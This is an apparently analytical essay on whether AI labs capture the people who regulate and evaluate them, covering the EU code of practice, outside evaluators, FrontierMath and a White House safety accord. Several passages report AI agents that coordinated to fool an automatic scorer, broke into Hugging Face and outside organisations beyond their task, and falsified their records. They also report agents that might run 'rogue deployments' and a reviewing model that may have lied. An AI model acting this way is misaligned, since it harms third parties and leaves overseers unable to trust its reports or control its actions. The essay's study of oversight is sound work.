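The clearest weakening concerned discrimination. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that providers of the most advanced models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could choose to consider. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, in March 2025 that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what they had agreed. Their letter, signed by Brando Benifei and others (2025), asked her to reject any code that didn't reflect the Act's principles.

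The final code partly reversed this change. It names four risks that these providers must always assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also requires them to look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights. But the providers do this search themselves, and they have considerable room to decide that a risk isn't serious enough to count.

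The requirement for outside evaluation became firmer. The first draft asked companies to allow independent assessment where appropriate, while the final code makes it the default for the most advanced models. A company can skip it if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work. The company still chooses the evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. The AI Office has since held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, which it describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

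On copyright, the third draft called for companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether others had followed websites' instructions to crawlers when collecting data. The final code dropped this measure. The European Writers' Council (2025), which took part in the drafting, had already complained that the procedure favoured industry.

### Whether the companies captured the code

The code suits Carpenter and Moss's test better than most AI cases do. The Act provides a fairly definite benchmark for the public interest, and some of its negotiators said the drafts of the code fell short. The companies also clearly tried to weaken the code.

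The evidence that the companies caused the changes is weaker. The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to object to the code, and the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive. The experts may have thought that other parts of the Act dealt with discrimination better. The firmer rule on outside evaluation also counts against the simplest version of the complaint, that the companies got whatever they wanted.

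Researchers could learn more by comparing each company's comments with the next draft and reading the experts' reasons for each change. If the experts repeatedly adopted changes that only the labs had asked for, and gave no other reason, the case for capture would be much stronger. Influence through private meetings would be harder to trace, which is another reason to object to such meetings.

### What news reports can show

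A broader study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), lists 27 mechanisms of industry influence in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as the revolving door), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

Seventy-nine of the instances came from 25 articles chosen at random from 100 that researchers had collected in a private forum. The other 170 came from 75 Reuters articles published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article separately. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35, so they discussed their disagreements and settled on a final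 list. With so little initial agreement, another team could easily arrive at a different total.

The study shows that reporters documented many kinds of industry pressure, and it gives other researchers a useful list of things to look for. It also found ten revolving-door cases, six in the US, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the officials still had a stake in a company while in office.

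But the counts don't measure how common each kind of pressure is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. The forum articles were collected on the subject of capture, so the high figure isn't surprising. The low Reuters figure doesn't mean lobbying was rare, since much of it happens in private and a short news story may not mention it.

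Some of the mechanisms also fall outside the stricter definition of capture. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't necessarily influenced a regulator, and a minister who repeats an industry's argument may sincerely believe it. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, the researchers would have to follow a particular rule and show that industry pressure changed it. Birhane and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. They might be right, but the 249 instances don't establish this, and the researchers acknowledge that their results don't address causal effects.

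### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission now lists 21 that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

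Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the code contains commitments that at least one large company didn't want to make. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so it is also hard to see it as a barrier that incumbents built against small competitors, which was Dickinson's fear about AI laws.

The signatories now have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. This gives them a regular way to influence how the regulator interprets it. Critics also have a channel in the Act's Advisory Forum, but it is broader, representing both business and civil society. In November 2026 the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). She had co-written an article criticising the code's treatment of human rights.

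### Staff and conflicts of interest

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, but only 38 worked in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more. Pour Demain, an advocacy group, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

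The office pays its staff on the EU's fixed scales, which makes it hard to compete with the labs for talent. EU staff rules bar officials from handling matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, officials must report any new job, and the Commission can forbid one that is connected with their recent work and conflicts with the Commission's interests. As written, this is stricter than the US federal rule, which mostly restricts contact with the former agency, but its strictness in practice depends on how often the Commission forbids a job.

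A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the office. During their two-year term, members can't be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the office can dismiss anyone who breaks these rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets these conditions but requires no cooling-off period before or after the term. It also doesn't ban owning shares outright, though members would have to declare any that might compromise their independence.

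Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. But Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models using access the labs provide. Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, who led the drafting of the code, are also on the panel. These four know what the code was meant to achieve, but they may be slow to conclude that it isn't working.

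The evidence from these backgrounds is mixed. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, one of the organisations that urged EU leaders in November to enforce the rules fully.

The panel can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model if a majority of its members agree. To request information from a company, it needs the support of a third of its members, and the office can refuse the request. A few members friendly to a lab therefore couldn't easily protect it, but a cautious office could by refusing these requests.

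### What the Commission has done with its powers

Before August 2026 the EU depended on the labs' goodwill for access to models. It got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only after a delay of about three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Britain's institute, which has no legal powers, had already tested Anthropic's Mythos in April. Technical staff and good relations with the labs evidently did more to secure access than a law that wasn't yet enforceable.

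The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, described the Office's earlier supervision as "very cooperative".

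Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission may just have been avoiding asking the same questions twice. But informal conversations leave less of a record than formal requests, and companies with better contacts in Brussels are more likely to have had those conversations.

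OpenAI and Anthropic soon came under scrutiny. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both labs told the Commission before the incidents became public, officials said in a report published by Euronext, and both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*, citing Euronews). In September, a Commission spokesman had warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission asked both labs for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices.

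One wouldn't expect a regulator controlled by the labs to act this way. But the only actions made public so far are questions and warnings, which place little burden on the labs. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the Act doesn't cover them, the Commission has little authority over some of the most dangerous things that happen inside a lab. That would be a weakness in the law rather than capture, unless the labs obtained the exemption to limit that authority.

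Uuk reports that the organisations that wrote to EU leaders in November also warned that the strictest duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these claims. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since 10 August sets out how companies must give access to their models and how the Commission selects independent experts to evaluate them. These evaluations could make the labs' declarations more accurate, as the back-checks did for Gujarat's pollution readings, provided the Commission also evaluates companies that seem to be complying, not only those already in trouble.

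## Private evaluators that depend on AI labs for access

The EU's code makes outside evaluation the default for the most advanced models, but only a few private organisations can do it. The best known are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Apollo Research in London, which both study whether AI agents could escape their developers' control. None of these evaluators has a legal right to see an unreleased model, so they need the labs' permission.

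### Staff and money

Beth Barnes founded METR after working at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo after working in academic research and at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress.

METR gets most of its funding from donations. It states on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and that it can't take donations from frontier lab employees. It does accept large amounts of free use of the labs' models, for its general research and engineering as well as its evaluations. During one six-day investigation at OpenAI, it used about $400,000 worth. Donors could in principle pay for the labs' publicly available models, but they can't buy access to unreleased ones.

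METR also receives donations from the UK AI Security Institute and payment from the EU's AI Office for technical help. Government money makes METR less dependent on the labs, but it can create other conflicts. For example, METR is due to review the UK institute's July hacking incident, so it will be examining one of its funders.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a market rate, because evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. The fee can't depend on the result, and Apollo refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in one of those organisations don't take part in its evaluation.

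These rules prevent the crudest ways of buying a result. But a client that dislikes Apollo's report can still hire a different evaluator next time, as Gujarat's factories could with their auditors. Labs can also deny METR further access if they dislike its report, even though METR avoids depending on fees.

### Influence without payment

A lab decides which evaluators get access, how long they have and what they may publish. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. In 2025, METR had limited time to test OpenAI's o3 and warned that more effort might have drawn out stronger performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

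The best evidence of how this dependence affects an evaluator comes from METR itself. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the labs' agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to veto the report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

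However, METR had let any company drop out silently before approving the use of its information. It also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the labs had affected its judgement. It challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Each of these choices is defensible, but together they made the report less critical of the labs without any lab having to ask. The missing comparisons may matter most, because a lab has less reason to improve if nobody can see that it is worse than its competitors. Nothing shows that the labs set out to change METR's conclusions, so this isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. Still, overseers rarely admit that a relationship changed what they published, and a fully captured one probably wouldn't.

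A lab can also turn to a different evaluator. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic promised METR "wide-ranging access" after declining to let the UK institute test its latest model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). About five weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed the attacks by Claude Mythos 5. The timing would fit Anthropic punishing the institute for an adverse finding. But the institute's own security had just failed, which would have been a legitimate reason to withhold a powerful model. The refusal didn't end the relationship, since the institute reported on Mythos 5.2 in December.

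### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of hundreds of very hard maths problems. The problems were new and Epoch kept most of them private, so a model shouldn't have been able to learn the answers from the internet. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2%.

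Epoch disclosed only then, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this, and a public dispute over the arrangement began in January 2025.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch "should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch planned to check OpenAI's scores using problems OpenAI had never seen, but was still preparing them when OpenAI announced the result.

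No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated when it reported 25% the previous December, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the higher score.

Both sides had ordinary reasons for the deal. Epoch needed money to pay mathematicians, and OpenAI wanted a hard test and may not have wanted competitors to know about it. The contract alone stopped Epoch from telling people something they needed to know to judge the result, without anyone having to bribe Epoch or falsify a score.

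Epoch has since received far more money from philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $70,000 from the foundation Coefficient Giving for FrontierMath in March 2025. By October 2026, the foundation had given Epoch more than $34 million in total. This should make it easier for Epoch to refuse a contract like OpenAI's, though Epoch now depends heavily on one donor.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

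In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for ways to cheat found each other, set up a message board and eventually broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

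METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They took part even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their task. About 7% of the agents whose records METR studied had also falsified parts of those records, though apparently only in small experiments.

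OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. After the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and ended with about 1,300, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. Their access was much better than METR's in its early tests.

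But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed to only seven questions, one of which it had added itself. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the role of training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent another incident. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's data directly or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

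They also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

METR published findings that OpenAI can't have welcomed, including that the agents falsified records and were willing to do what they knew was out of bounds. But OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in, so METR added detail to a known scandal. OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained the main model and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR said it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators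 in future had affected its drafting and redaction decisions.

The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did but weak evidence about whether OpenAI should have stopped them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until July. An investigator with the NTSB's independence would surely have asked why they didn't understand it sooner.

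### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman then made the same commitment for OpenAI.

Anthropic has made the most visible progress. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

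METR had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, before the pledge. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was so uncertain that METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

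Readers can't properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, because competitors would want to know how a lab doubled its speed, but the same reason could justify redacting almost anything in such a report.

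METR still published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that AI made its research less than twice as fast. In a confidential version, it was less sure and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was accurate but misleading, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

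METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Each group gets the resources OpenAI thinks its assessment needs, rather than the general access an employee might have. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months rather than permanently, and METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run.

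Apollo's terms are fairly good on paper. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer tells Apollo about an undocumented problem, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by refusing to confirm them, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

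Goodfire's role looks more like consulting. It will give its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it plans to publish some. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't much of an independent check.

### Better information and closer ties

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a strong argument for working inside the labs. It points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a lab uses internally for months before releasing them, or never releases.

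The drawback is that evaluators who spend months beside a lab's staff may start to see things as the lab does. One supervisor at the New York Fed claimed to have seen this happen within three weeks. METR's evaluators are better protected than Boeing's designees were, because Anthropic doesn't pay them or decide their promotions. But they may hope to work at Anthropic one day, and METR will want to be invited back.

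On present evidence, the access seems worth the risk. An evaluator without it would never have seen the private report or found the 1.97. The labs could also reduce the risk fairly easily. Evaluators could rotate their staff between companies, and a second evaluator with the same access, rather than the lab, could settle disputes over what to redact as confidential. Longer contracts that a lab can't cancel after an unfavorable report would also help.

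None of this would give an evaluator power over the lab. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that at most labs, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions.

### Proposed rules for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes the most detailed proposals for protecting evaluators' independence. Auditors would disclose financial relationships with the companies they audit, and lead auditors would hold no direct equity in them. The paper also proposes cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between labs and auditors, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board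 would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

One framework for AI audits defines four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. So even an honest and independent evaluator can't currently guarantee that a lab hasn't misled it.

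Apollo's equity rule addresses the most obvious conflict, but it has gaps. A junior tester who decides when to stop probing a model may affect the result as much as the lead auditor does, and disclosing that tester's shares doesn't remove the financial interest. A total ban would be safer but would exclude many former lab employees unless they sold their shares. Anthropic's own criteria are stricter in one respect, since under them evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating. Neither that rule nor Apollo's mentions shares in a competitor.

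Evaluators have also begun to set standards for themselves. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum with contributions from METR, is a disclosure standard that covers the access, independence and transparency of outside evaluations. If evaluators follow it, readers should be able to tell more easily whether an evaluator investigated freely or a lab tightly controlled the work. But a disclosure standard can't make a lab offer better terms, and an evaluator that insists on it may lose the work to one that doesn't.

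*Frontier AI Auditing* has many contributors with ties to the industry. Miles Brundage, Steven Adler, Girish Sastry and Cullen O'Keefe used to work at OpenAI. Others work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work if auditing became normal. All three organizations signed agreements with OpenAI ten months after the paper came out. These ties are a reason to check whether the paper's proposals are too lenient on evaluators. On the whole they don't seem to be, since cooling-off periods and an outside body with the power to withdraw accreditation would restrict the contributors' own employers.

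### Shared funders and friendships

Rules about fees and shares don't cover philanthropy or friendship, which also connect the labs to the people who test them. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has funded both Epoch and Apollo. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its staff had "close personal ties" to groups that benefited from its grants. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and later joined Anthropic.

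METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its donors, but it has ties to this network. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators METR sent to OpenAI, used to work at Open Philanthropy. METR also receives donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has mostly distributed Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round. METR bans donations from lab employees but not from lab investors.

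Critics see a small group of friends who fund, build and check the same technology. They worry that its members will go easy on Anthropic in particular, or will all neglect the same risks. When people raised Karnofsky's marriage as a conflict of interest, he replied that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would tend to reduce the value of his family's shares. Defenders can also point out that few other donors would pay for this work when it began, and that the obvious alternative was money from the labs.

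METR's public record gives little support to the charge of favouritism. It has published awkward findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic, including the one about Anthropic's misleading wording. The worry about shared blind spots is harder to dismiss, because METR, Apollo and many of their funders are all especially concerned about losing control of AI. An evaluator that shares its funders' beliefs can keep studying that risk and neglect others without any pressure from them.

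Donors from outside the network would help. METR already has some, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. Such donors could also pay a team with no ties to the AI safety movement to repeat one of METR's assessments, if a lab gave that team access.

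## Auditors under the White House accord and the bills to license them

The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI work under agreements that each company negotiated for itself. The White House accord commits six companies to some kind of outside check, and two rival proposals for Congress would legally require such checks. The companies have until the end of December to hire their auditors, and neither proposal is law, so for now we can judge little beyond their designs.

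### What the six companies promised

Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build AI models, didn't sign. The accord has four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

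- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should also keep it from breaking into other computer systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

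This is a sensible structure, much like the one large companies use for their financial controls. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

The companies also had a large part in writing the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that the leaders had drafted a list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they will probably write many of the standards their auditors check them against.

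Trump expects the companies to behave, even without penalties, because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. He also predicted that they would be "policing each other". According to the text, turning the four steps into law may make sense "over time".

### An auditor before a standard

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan lists what they agreed:

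| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor and published a timetable for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, convened the independent directors to check compliance |

The deadline for appointing an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards. In that month, a company could ask its new auditor to help write the standards, since the auditor may know more about the subject than anyone on the board. But the auditor would then be checking its own advice.

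The board committee's first meeting is due on the same day as the standards, and the companies promised only to "aim" for that date. Few directors will have an outside audit to read by then, so they will mostly have to rely on what their company's staff tell them.

### Who the auditor answers to

Each company hires its own auditor, and the four commitments don't stop it from setting the fee or replacing an auditor it dislikes. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits.

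The published deadlines don't name any auditors. Since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", Anthropic and OpenAI could probably count the outside evaluators they already work with. Another signatory could hire an accounting firm to confirm that its safety documents exist and that managers signed them. This would be much less informative than METR's work but might satisfy the accord equally well.

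The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the four commitments don't include publishing them. If a company keeps them private, outsiders can't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

The board committee could make the auditor more independent of management. Under the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, a committee of independent directors hires and oversees the financial auditor at companies listed on US stock markets. The AI companies could give their new committees the same job at almost no cost. This would help least where one person controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so a director who backed an auditor against him could lose their seat.

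### The task force

Trump told reporters that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The task force's report should be due around the start of February.

Clayton knows audit regulation well and should already be aware that auditors sometimes cheat. A former Wall Street lawyer, he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when it replaced the PCAOB's board and penalised KPMG over the leaked inspection plans.

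The vice-chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Michael, a former Uber executive, became the Pentagon's head of research and engineering in 2025. Before Kupor took over the government's personnel office, he was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Ferguson is a government lawyer who became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also attended the December meeting. He used to be an executive at Scale AI, which sold training data to the labs.

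None of the five came directly from a frontier lab, but Kupor's and Kratsios's former employers profited from the labs' growth. That is a reason to ask whether they still hold shares and have recused themselves from any decisions, though it isn't evidence that they have favoured anyone. Anthropic also has reason to worry that the task force might be biased against it, because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

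The task force has pressed companies to set dates, but it has no announced power to reject an auditor or see an audit. Even a tough chair would therefore have to rely mainly on the president's influence over the companies.

### Audit firms that want rules for auditors

Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships before they start, independent reviews of their work, and accreditation "where appropriate". Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from careless ones who undercut them.

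Both firms would profit from such rules. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and an accreditation requirement would bring it customers and keep out some competitors. Stigler's account of industries that obtain regulation for this purpose applies to auditors too.

The argument about undercutting is still right, and Gujarat's old system of pollution audits supports it. Factories there usually paid less for an audit than a proper one cost, so an honest auditor who charged full price would have struggled to find clients.

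The details of an accreditation rule would decide which auditors it helps. A rule requiring years of experience in corporate auditing would favour firms like Schellman and might exclude METR, which has found more problems with frontier models than any accounting firm has. If applicants instead had to find flaws planted in a test model, the rule would favour whoever was good at finding them. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified for the whole job.

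### Why start with voluntary steps

The best argument for the accord is speed. Its signatories promised to have auditors within about three months, while Congress hasn't passed a law. Nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier lab well, and a law written now might lock in poor methods. A year of voluntary audits could show which records auditors need and where companies resist, which could help Congress write better rules. Britain's institute also got early access to models through goodwill while the EU, which had a law, was still waiting.

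Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

Other academics were more sceptical. Robin Jia, also at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

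Voluntary steps are most useful when companies expect a law if those steps fail. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and Basu reads this as a claim that the job is done. If legislators agree, the accord could delay the law that is supposed to follow it. Olney thought railroads would gain the same advantage from a commission that supervised them mostly in name.

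### Companies that did police each other

Trump's idea has a serious precedent. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the year ended, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant belongs to INPO.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers borrowed from other operators. The team checks equipment and watches how people work, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The industry's chief executives hear the ratings at a closed meeting every year, but the public doesn't see them. An executive whose plant is rated badly has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could ruin them all. Ratings also affect what a plant pays the industry's mutual insurer.

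The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged that it had made plants much safer. His title refers to the operators' shared fate, which is partly set by law. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor must help pay the damages.

Rees also found that peer pressure depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut a plant down. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The closure deprived the owner of income, and when INPO then pressed for new leadership, the company's two most senior executives left.

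The evidence suggests that INPO improved safety but doesn't prove it, because federal rules became stricter in the same years. The system has also failed badly. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the commission had caught. INPO's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often it misses problems. A campaign group sued to obtain some of INPO's reports in the 1980s and lost in 1992.

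### What the AI companies lack

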